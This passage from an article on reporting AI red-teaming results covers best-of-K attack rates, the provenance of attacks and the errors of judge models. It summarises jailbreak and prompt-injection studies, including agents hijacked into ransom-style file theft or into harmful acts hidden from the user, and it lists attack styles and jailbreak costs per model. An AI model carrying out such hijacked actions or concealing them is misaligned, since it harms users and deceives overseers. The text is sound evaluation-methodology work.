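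| Setting | Share of attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | Number expected if all scenarios were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | About 27 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | About 9 |

The last column applies the best-of-K formula to the attempt rates. Opus 5 seems equally robust in both settings when measured by attempts, but the attacker succeeded in about a third of the coding scenarios and in only one computer-use scenario, which accounted for all of the roughly 15 successes in that setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's successor, describes the newer model's prompt injection results as similar or better.

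Results for an older model followed a different pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If all the goals had been equally vulnerable, the formula would give about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The first estimate is close, but the second is far too high, so the single-attempt rate was not enough to predict the rate at a hundred attempts, presumably because some goals were much harder to reach than others.

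*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses jailbreaking experiments in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. This decline is slower than the formula implies for a single goal, where the chance of failing every time shrinks by the same factor with each attempt. A fitted curve may help a tester estimate the success rate at a K too large to test, but fitting it requires results at several values of K.

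### Which K to report

The right number of attempts (K) depends on the attacker. Someone who must get past a bank's AI agent before the bank notices may have only one or two. Someone who plants hidden instructions on a public web page may get a fresh attempt with every agent that reads it. Anthropic points out that its tests are generous to attackers, who in practice usually don't know the exact deployment and risk detection with each attempt. That is a fair reason not to treat the best-of-200 figure as a forecast, but a report should still give more than the single-attempt figure, because customers face different attackers and can choose the relevant K only if the report covers several.

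A report also needs to give results for each task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five kinds of malicious task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an average success rate of 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Some succeeded far more often than others, and the average does not show that a dangerous one, downloading and running a malicious program, succeeded frequently.

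If testers record the number of successes for each goal, readers can work out the rate for any smaller K themselves. Suppose c of n attempts at a goal succeeded. The chance that K attempts drawn at random from those n include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Averaging this over all the goals gives the best-of-K rate. In the computer-use tests on Opus 5, about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded in one scenario, so ten attempts at that scenario would have a 55% chance of at least one success. Spread over the 14 scenarios, this gives a best-of-10 rate of about 3.9%, compared with 0.54% for one attempt and 7.1% for 200.

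This calculation treats the attempts as interchangeable. If the attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are better than earlier ones, and the report should give the share of goals reached within one attempt, within ten, and so on. Testers who stop at the first success should say so, because they cannot then count how often attempts at the same goal would have succeeded.

The report must also define an attempt. In the test of Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards, an attacker could make 400 calls on one task. One tester might count those calls as a single attempt and another might count them as 400, so if both published a "single-attempt" success rate, the two rates would measure very different things.

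Even standard labels for success rates can be ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use "Top-1" for at least two quantities: the share of goals reached by at least one of several attacks, and the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. If ten attacks each succeed on four of 100 goals, and no two succeed on the same goal, the rate is 40% by the first definition and 4% by the second.

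Developers' model reports differ in a similar way. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic gave rates per attempt and per scenario for Opus 4.8, whereas OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a "robustness score" for one type of connection, where higher is better. Subtracting that score from 100% would make lower numbers better in both reports, but the figures would still estimate different quantities.

### An inadequate disclosure and an adequate one

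The developer of Models A and B might write:

> We red-teamed both models extensively using 100 harmful prompts and our latest safeguards. The attack success rate was 4% for Model A and 8% for Model B, which shows that Model A is safer.

This answers almost none of the questions that the bare figures left open. An adequate disclosure takes more space (the details below are invented, including the results for more than one attempt):

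> From 12 to 20 May we tested Model A, version 3.1.4, and Model B, version 2.7.0, through the API. Both had our standard customer-service instructions, a temperature of 1.0, extended thinking on and no tools. The input and output filters that customers receive (release 18) were on, and fallback to other models was off. Attackers could send any text and saw all answers and blocking notices, but could not change the instructions or settings. We drew 100 goals at random from the 600 requests in our fraud test set and used the same goals for both models. A goal counts as reached if an answer gives specific help with committing the fraud, beyond general information. An attempt is one new conversation of up to five messages. Attackers made 50 attempts at each goal on each model. They did not use the results of one attempt to plan the next, and they continued after a success. Model A's success rate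 was 4% with one attempt per goal, 31% with ten and 72% with fifty. Model B's was 8%, 9% and 9%. The appendix lists each goal's category, severity and number of successes.

On these figures, Model A is safer only against an attacker who gets very few attempts, so Model B is the better choice for a customer who expects persistent attackers. The developer would still need to explain where the attacks came from, how often the judge was wrong and how much the rates might vary by chance.

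The longer version contains no prompts or working methods, and the appendix can identify each goal by a number and a broad category. If even the categories are sensitive, the developer can still publish how many goals had no successes in 50 attempts, how many had one, and so on up to 50. Readers can calculate the rate for any K up to 50 from that list alone.

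## Reporting where the attacks came from

The longer disclosure for Models A and B reports 50 attempts at each goal but not who devised them. The attempts could have come from a public list or from specialists who had spent a month studying the two models. A 4% success rate would be an impressive result for a model's defenses if specialists devised the attacks, but unremarkable if they came from a public list.

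**Attack provenance** covers who or what made the attacks, when, with what resources, and whether the developer had seen them before. Attacks may come from in-house staff, hired experts, a public contest, an automated generator, a published collection, or a combination of these. Each source tends to miss different problems. In-house staff know the safeguards but may overlook the same weaknesses as the colleagues who designed them. An automated generator is steered toward attacks that its scoring program rewards, and Feffer and colleagues note that developers often train such programs on existing datasets that cover only some kinds of offensive answer. A published collection is cheap and easy to reuse, but the developer of the tested model can read it too.

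### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Whether attacks are **fixed** or **adaptive** probably affects results more than anything else about where they came from. A fixed attack stays the same whatever the target does, while an adaptive attacker studies the target's defences and keeps changing the attack until it works.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Some of these defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some rely on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the original developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and 71% of the time against the most resistant filter.

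CAISI had found a similar gap in a commercial model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. The model resisted known prompt injection attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI then developed new attacks for it with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

| Target | Tester | Success with fixed attacks | Success with adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
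| Two defences that give the user's own request more emphasis | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| A model trained to resist known injections | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | CAISI | 11% | 81% |

The developers reported the 2% in the second row from their own test on a public benchmark, and Nasr and colleagues used 80 cases from that benchmark. The cases therefore differ somewhat, but this difference could hardly explain a gap of 94 percentage points.

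A report should describe what the attackers knew about a defence, as well as whether they could adapt. One of the 12 defences runs the model a second time with a harmless request and compares its behaviour in the two runs. An automated attacker that knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and one that knew the full design succeeded 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their results show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort it takes to make them fail. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using the figures to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed. A low success rate with fixed attacks is still decent evidence about the many real attackers who copy what they find online, as long as the report labels it as evidence about that group.

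### Hours, money and skill

Two systems can have the same success rate even if one took far more work to break. UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts broke the earlier system in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The later one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new attack. Once found, the two attacks had about the same success rate.

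This is only one measurement per system, and another expert might have been quicker or luckier. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It also found that experts took much longer to break the same model for biological misuse than for other harmful requests, so testers should report hours for each category of goal.

Testers can also measure effort in money. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four models for the research organisation FAR.AI on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They built attacks by combining techniques from a set of 67, mostly taken from public sources. Some combinations were random, and experts chose the others. The researchers called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons. The table's lower limit of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's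 announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

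The experts drew on the same techniques as the random search, but their combinations were about 12 times as likely to be universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5. If a report's only description of its attacks were "combinations of known techniques", readers could not tell which of these results to expect.

The exact costs depend on the calculation method, though Timm and colleagues found that other methods gave the same ranking of the models. They left out adaptive attacks, so the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence about attackers who combine known techniques without adjusting them to the target, but much weaker evidence about attackers who adjust them.

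### What a public contest measures

Contests attract many people with different ideas, but organisers have little control over where participants put their effort. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a contest that Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, in 41 scenarios such as sorting email or fixing code. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid this from its user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

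To treat the models evenly, the organisers replaced their names with random ones, different for each participant, so that nobody could target a particular company's product. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. But participants chose what to attack, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. If those people happened to like one model's scenarios, its rate would rise. Readers need at least the number of attackers and attempts for each model.

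Prizes can distort the figures too. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and set the same tasks with and without various defences. A filter called PromptGuard seemed to make things worse, because on five of the six models a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter on than with it off. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with the filter and 9.3% without it.

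A filter that only blocks material is unlikely to help an attacker. The scoring may explain the result, because it rewarded short attacks, with an extra $200 for the shortest successful one on each task. People who had already succeeded therefore had a reason to keep sending shorter versions, and each one that worked counted as another success. Differences in who attempted which task may also have contributed. Either way, these percentages do not measure the filter's effect, and readers of a report that left out the prize rules would have no reason to suspect this.

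On a selected set of tasks, the participants in this contest together beat every defence, while an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time. This is a good reason to include people in a red team, but it does not show that one person does better than a program given the same time, because the human result combines the attempts of many participants.

### Attacks carried over from another model

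Testers can build attacks on the target itself (direct attacks) or reuse attacks built on another model (transfer attacks). After the Gray Swan contest, the researchers tried successful attacks from one model on the others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed on more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way around. A low success rate for attacks developed on a less robust model is therefore poor evidence that the target is robust.

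Suppose the testers built their attacks on Model B and then reused them on Model A. A could then be more vulnerable than B and still have the lower rate, 4% against 8%, because the attacks were tailored to B.

Testers make a similar mistake if they adjust an attack until it works on certain goals and then report its success on those same goals, which exaggerates how well it will work on others. CAISI avoided this in its tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by developing the attacks on a random subset of the tasks and measuring the 81% success rate on the rest. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

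Picking the best attack after seeing the scores also exaggerates the success rate. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good attacks, each with an independent 4% chance of success on each of 100 goals. The best of the ten will succeed on about seven goals on average by luck alone, so a tester who reports only that attack will give a rate of about 7% when the true rate is 4%. Testers can remove this exaggeration by choosing the attack on one set of goals and scoring it on another, and a report should say whether they did.

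Selection also affects published collections. Dziemian and colleagues compiled 2,679 attacks from the contest, taking up to nine successful ones for each combination of model and scenario. Every attack in the collection therefore beat at least one of the 13 models. A new model would probably do better on the collection than those 13 even if it were no more robust, because none of the attacks were selected for beating it.

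### What the developer had already seen

Developers should learn from attacks, but they can't then cite results on the same attacks as evidence of general robustness. The model whose attack success rate went from 2% to 96% had been trained to resist known injections, and the training did little against new ones. Similarly, the "over 99%" figure for Anthropic's new filter on Fable 5 measures how well the company fixed a technique it already knew about. The figure is useful for that purpose, but it doesn't reliably predict how well the filter will handle the next technique.

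Comparisons between versions of the same model can be misleading if the developers already have the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a team that tests a system on a benchmark and then tests a new version months later, unaware that the developers have added the benchmark to the training data. The procedure is identical, but the two scores no longer measure the same thing. Even without retraining, a developer may block the exact wording of a well-known attack. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they reworded the public attacks they used.

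Companies may also have seen different attacks. After the Gray Swan contest, the organisers gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on models with public parameters. They published another 95 attacks. Receiving these attacks should help the partners improve their models, but anyone who later compares companies on the same collection will need to know which attacks each company received and whether it trained on them. The organisers plan further contests with new scenarios, partly because fixed collections go out of date.

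A developer should give separate success rates for attacks that it had trained or patched against and for attacks it had not seen. Sometimes it won't know which group an attack belongs to, because training data contains huge amounts of text from the internet. The attack's date helps, because the model cannot have learned from an attack written after training ended, although the developer may still have updated a filter.

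### Where the goals came from

The origin of the goals matters as much as the origin of the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues checked a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that other researchers had based on the usage policies of major AI companies. Only one of the ten political requests clearly violated OpenAI's policy. The adult-content requests had similar problems. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another how subscriptions to adult websites work.

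The original results contained a warning sign. When the researchers sent the requests once, with no attack, the judge counted between 31% and 52% of them as successes, depending on the model. In some categories the figure was between 80% and 94%. This could mean that the models were very unsafe or that many of the requests were harmless. Testers should publish the success rate for unaltered requests, which takes little effort to measure and helps readers see when to look more closely at the goals.

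Counting harmless goals can reverse a comparison between models. If six of the eight goals reached on Model B were harmless and all four reached on Model A were harmful, attackers would have reached more harmful goals on Model A (four) than on Model B (two).

Small details of a policy can decide whether a goal belongs in the set. One of the borderline political requests was for scripts to use when calling voters during a campaign. OpenAI's policy prohibited campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics", and the request didn't mention any. OpenAI has since changed the policy several times, so the reviewers had to use the version that was probably in force during the original study. A report should identify the policy and its version, who wrote the goals, who checked them and how many they rejected.

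A set of goals can also leave out serious harms. One public benchmark did not cover running malicious programs, stealing data in bulk or sending personalised phishing emails, so CAISI added tasks for them. The agent often carried out these added tasks.

Developers sometimes help write the attackers' goals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta all had models in the Gray Swan contest and helped design its scenarios. They know a lot about how people use agents, and there is no sign that their involvement biased the results. But a company that helps choose the goals knows in advance what attackers will try to achieve, so the report should disclose the company's role.

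### Whether provenance helps attackers

Developers can disclose most of this information without helping attackers or exposing the people they hired. UK AISI published the hours its experts needed without naming the two systems or describing the attacks. Timm and colleagues named the models and the types of technique, but sent the unredacted transcripts only to the companies concerned. Readers can interpret a rate much better if they know the class of attack, its date, the effort behind it and the developer's prior exposure to it, and a report can give all of this without including the text of an attack.

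The worry that disclosure helps attackers is more reasonable when the flaw hasn't been fixed. If a report states that a public attack broke a named model in ten minutes, attackers know that a quick search will find an attack that works. The developer can fix the flaw before publishing the report, or withhold that detail until the flaw is fixed.

Readers could also identify some specialists from a job title, especially in a field as small as biological weapons. The report can give the size of the team, its broad areas of expertise, the total hours and the method of payment, and disclose names only in a confidential audit.

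### A provenance disclosure for Models A and B

The developer could add the following to its earlier disclosure (the details are again invented):

> We tried 50 attacks once each on every one of the final 100 goals, in random order. The attacks used invented roles (21), false claims of authority (17) and disguised wording (12). Thirty came from two public collections dated last year. The other 20 came from six outside specialists, four in payment fraud and two in attacking language models, who worked between 3 and 28 April. They spent 240 hours, split equally between the two models, and we paid them by the hour with no bonus for success. They knew that both models had filters but not how the filters worked. They wrote 46 attacks and tested them on 40 goals that were not among the final 100. We kept the ten that worked best on each model, used all 20 on both, and made no changes after 30 April.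 We used no automated attacker. We had trained Model A, but not Model B, on the 30 public attacks, and had not trained either model or adjusted the filters against the 20 new ones. On Model A, 15 of 3,000 attempts with public attacks succeeded (0.5%), as did 185 of 2,000 with new attacks (9.3%). On Model B, the figures were 240 of 3,000 (8%) and 160 of 2,000 (8%). Our policy staff wrote the fraud test set in January from version 4 of our fraud policy. An outside fraud investigator checked it and removed 45 requests that a model could answer without breaking the policy, which left 600. When we sent the final 100 goals as requests once each without any attack, Model A gave no harmful answers and Model B gave three.

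The overall rates are still 4% and 8%, but Model A's depends heavily on the mix of attacks. With only the public attacks, the developer would have reported 0.5% for A and 8% for B. With only the new ones, A's rate would have been slightly higher than B's. Model A is still a sensible choice for a customer mainly concerned about people who try an attack from the internet once and give up. But its lead comes entirely from attacks it had trained on, so the developer can't justify calling it safer in general.

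## Reporting how success was judged

Models A and B each produced 5,000 answers in the tests, and a judge had to decide whether each answer gave specific help with fraud. If the judge made more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's, those mistakes alone could explain the gap between 4% and 8%.

The choice of judge can greatly change the reported success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that use languages with little training data. Their average success rate was 96.0% when judged by keyword matching and 2.7% when judged by an AI model with detailed scoring instructions. The keyword judge probably counted any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success, even if it was gibberish or a refusal in another language.

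### Kinds of judge and what to disclose

| Judge | Main weakness | What to disclose, besides error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Cannot tell a harmful answer from a useless one | The full list of phrases and the languages it covers |
| Trained classifier | Applies the definition of harm in its training data, which may not be the tester's | Name, version and cut-off score |
| General AI model with a rubric | Verdicts can change with the model version or the wording of the instructions | Exact version, instructions, settings and cut-offs, and what the judge could see |
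| Lay person | May not know whether technical instructions would work | Number of people, training, guidelines and how often they agreed |
| Expert | Slow and expensive, so usually sees only a small sample | Field, number of experts, how often they agreed and who settled disputes |

Every kind of judge needs a written success criterion, since otherwise nobody can tell whether its verdicts are right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six commonly used AI judges and found that each used a different definition of success. Such judges can differ in which answers they flag as well as in how many. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), one classifier flagged 4.4% of a set of answers as harmful and another flagged 0.3%. Only 0.12% were flagged by both, so the stricter classifier passed more than half of the answers that the more lenient one flagged.

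Criteria differ most over partial answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives practical help. In nine of the benchmark's eleven categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. An answer that condemns fraud but explains how to commit it is therefore a violation, and so is one that encourages fraud without giving any help. The second answer would not count under the criterion for Models A and B, which requires specific help.

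*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that attacks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so useless answers are a common problem. Even human labellers follow different rules for judging such answers. Labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, because the code was still an attempt to comply. But Timm and colleagues required technical answers to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to check.

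Some testers put useless answers in a separate class, so the unsafe rate depends on whether the total includes them. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that a judge classed 129 of a Llama model's answers in Swahili as unsafe, 88 as safe and 94 as invalid. The unsafe share is 41% of all the answers, but 59% if the invalid ones are left out.

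Timm and colleagues describe their own judge in enough detail for others to build something similar. The judge, an AI model called GPT-5.4-mini, gave each answer three scores from 0 to 1, for compliance with the request, relevance to the goal, and the share of listed harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on harmful details. A developer can publish all of this without releasing the lists of harmful details, which might help an attacker.

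### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones, so a report needs to give two rates. The **true-positive rate** (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the **false-positive rate** (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. An answer counts as harmful if careful people applying the written criterion would judge it harmful.

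The reported success rate combines correctly flagged harmful answers and wrongly flagged harmless ones. For one attempt per goal, its expected value is

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores. Attacks on each truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. Yet it reports an average success rate of 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These error rates produce that result:

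| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| System 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Half of System 1's answers are harmful. The judge correctly labels 0.76 of the harmful answers and 0.84 of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is the average of the two, 0.80, and the reported rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For System 2, the judge catches more harmful answers but also flags more harmless ones. A report that gave only the judge's accuracy would not show this difference.

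False positives matter even more when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose attacks on Models A and B both have a true success rate of 4%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 on both. If its FPR is 0.5% on Model A's answers, the expected reported rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.5% × 96%, or about 4%. If its FPR is 5% on Model B's answers, the expected rate is 0.9 × 4% + 5% × 96%, or about 8%. Judge error alone could therefore produce the developer's figures. A single kind of harmless answer, such as a warning that describes how a scam works, could cause the higher FPR if Model B gives it often and the judge misclassifies it.

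Repeated attempts magnify the effect of a judge's false positives. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge randomly flags 0.5% of its answers as harmful. With 50 attempts per goal, the judge would count 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%, of the goals as reached. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request had the highest success rate of those compared on one model, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

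### How well AI judges agree with people

Researchers usually check an AI judge by having people label a sample of the answers. They then report how often the judge and the people agree, or Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Simple agreement can be misleading. If 4% of answers are harmful, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 96% of the time. That judge's kappa would be 0, but kappa does not show whether a judge flags too much or too little.

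Two judges with almost the same agreement can make quite different errors. Timm and colleagues labelled 600 answers. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that accept audio, reports labels for 500 answers, assigned by people who did not know which defence was in use or how the judge had ruled. It also publishes the full counts, which show that the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 harmless answers and missed 3 of 186 harmful ones. The last column below applies the formula to a test in which 4% of answers are harmful.

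| Source | Agreement | FPR | Harmful answers missed | Rate the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 89.0% | 2.3% | 23.6% | 5.3% |
| *SARSteer* | 90.8% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 17.1% |

The judge with slightly better agreement would overstate the success rate more than fourfold. It might still be better for a test meant to find every possible failure, because it misses few.

Missed successes can matter just as much. In biology, the judge that Timm and colleagues used missed 33% of the successes that people identified. If it missed the same share for every combination of techniques, even a combination that always worked would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as a universal jailbreak. This may partly explain why they found no universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5. It can't be the only reason, because they found ten for the older Grok 4.3 with the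 same method. The labelled answers came from older versions of three of the four models on their leaderboard, so the judge may do better or worse on the new ones.

A report must also explain how the testers chose which answers to label. Timm and colleagues balanced part of their sample between answers the judge had flagged and answers it had not. This is a sensible way to find enough successes, but it can distort both error rates unless the testers adjust for it. Suppose 4% of answers are harmful and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. If people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers, about 157 of the 200 will be harmless. The judge will have flagged about 57 of those 157, so its FPR will appear to be 36%.

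The choice of sample probably explains much of the disagreement about how good AI judges are. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) used equal numbers of answers that automated judges had marked as successes and failures, and the HarmBench classifier, a popular judge, was right about 82% of them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which has 6,642 human labels, HarmBench was right only 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain requests and 58% on another's, while guessing would have scored 50%. People labelled only answers that another AI judge had already flagged, which left out almost all the plain refusals, so the judges would surely do better on a complete test. The result is still worrying, because these difficult answers determine how many of the reported successes are real.

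Judges' errors also vary with the target and the attack. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two judges with people on five models' answers. One judge, a GPT model, agreed with people much less on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 than on the others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining a request for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also suspect that when an attack adds strings of gibberish to a request, judges mistake nonsensical answers for harmful ones and count the attack as successful. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method.

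The human labels need checking too. Maple and colleagues had nine people label the same 40 answers. The reliability score was 0.88 for whether an answer was a violation, but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. The labellers apparently agreed more on whether an answer broke the rules than on why. Only one person labelled each remaining answer, so those labels have no such check.

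### Correcting for known errors

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It assumes that the judge does better than chance, meaning that its TPR is higher than its FPR. For Model B, with a reported rate of 8.4%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the corrected rate is (8.4 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 4%.

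But testers never know the exact error rates, and small mistakes in them can greatly distort a low success rate. Suppose people label 100 of Model B's answers as harmless, and the judge had flagged five of them. The true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. An FPR of 2% would give Model B a corrected rate of about 7.3%, while an FPR of 11% would give an impossible negative rate.

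*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty. In one of its examples, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and the raw rate is 30%. Even with unlimited test data, testers would need about 200 labelled answers to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval that wide would be too wide to separate 4% from 8%. Lee and colleagues also show that testers can narrow the interval by choosing how many answers of each type to label. When attacks rarely succeed, nearly all the uncertainty about the judge comes from its FPR. For a true rate of 4%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, their variance formula implies labelling about 17 harmless answers for every harmful one.

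The correction also fails if the labelled answers are unlike those in the test. Maple and colleagues give 37.9% as one of their judge's error rates and note that AI judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. If 37.9% is the false positive rate, it can't apply to the benchmark, where the judge flagged only 18.65% of answers to attacks, because the correction would produce a negative rate. The labelled answers came from 15 requests and 12 models and lacked two of the attacks, while the benchmark used 264 requests and eight models.

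The correction is also of little use when the reported rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations with transaction agents. This result could mean that the system never fails or that it fails in ways the judge never notices. Determining which is true requires independent human labels.

### One judge for every model

Most comparisons use the same judge for every model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends always using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders, so that evaluators compare the answers and not the judges. Its guidance excludes red teaming, but the reasoning carries over. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on two models, then

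reported gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

Any judge that does better than chance will then shrink the gap but keep the models in the right order.

Even so, the size of the gap can matter. Maple and colleagues grade models by dividing each one's rate by that of a reference model. Suppose the true rates are 1% for the reference and 4% for another model. The ratio is 4, which earns a grade of "Poor". A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% on both models would produce measured rates of about 5.9% and 8.4%, a ratio of only 1.4, which would earn a grade of "Good".

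The larger problem is that one judge can have different error rates on different models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on a set of common jailbreaks. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from grader errors, which were more common on the Claude models. In one test, a landlord who despised certain tenants asked what to say to them while staying within anti-discrimination law. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and advised applying them equally to everyone. The grader marked this as a failure, though it had correctly passed a blunt refusal from Sonnet 4.

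Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting an AI judge's verdicts with the same error rates for every model can make a comparison between models less accurate. Fiedler tested this on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the estimate was far too uncertain to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when those rates are poor or differ a lot between models.

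Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that its judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated. It reports results under several judges, which is good practice because readers can see whether a conclusion depends on a single judge. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One judge's accuracy was as low as 17% on answers that every other judge had got wrong, whereas it would have stayed at around 50% if the judges' mistakes had been independent.

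Developers can also train their models to satisfy a widely shared judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which starting an answer with an apology shifted AI judges' preferences by up to 98%. A developer that uses the judge's verdicts in training could unintentionally teach its model to sound safe to that judge. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by searching for answers that the judge flags, whether or not they are harmful. A report should therefore disclose whether the developer used the judge, or a closely related one, in training, and whether any attack used its verdicts.

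On balance, a shared judge is a reasonable default as long as people label answers from every model compared. The written criterion should stay the same, but evaluators have to measure the judge's error rates again for each model.

### A judging disclosure for Models A and B

The developer could add this (the details are invented):

> The judge was an AI model, version 5.2.1, at temperature 0. We gave it the goal and the full conversation but not the name of the model under test. Its instructions are in the appendix. It flagged answers that gave specific help with the fraud, even if they also contained a refusal or a warning. Answers too garbled to be useful counted as harmless and stayed in the total. We did not use this judge to train either model or to choose attacks. We randomly drew 100 flagged and 400 unflagged answers from each model. Two fraud investigators labelled all 1,000 without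 knowing the model or the judge's verdict. They agreed on 95%, and a third investigator settled the rest. For Model A, 90 of the flagged answers and 2 of the unflagged ones were harmful, compared with 45 and 1 for Model B. Most of the judge's mistakes on Model B were flagging warnings that described how a scam works.

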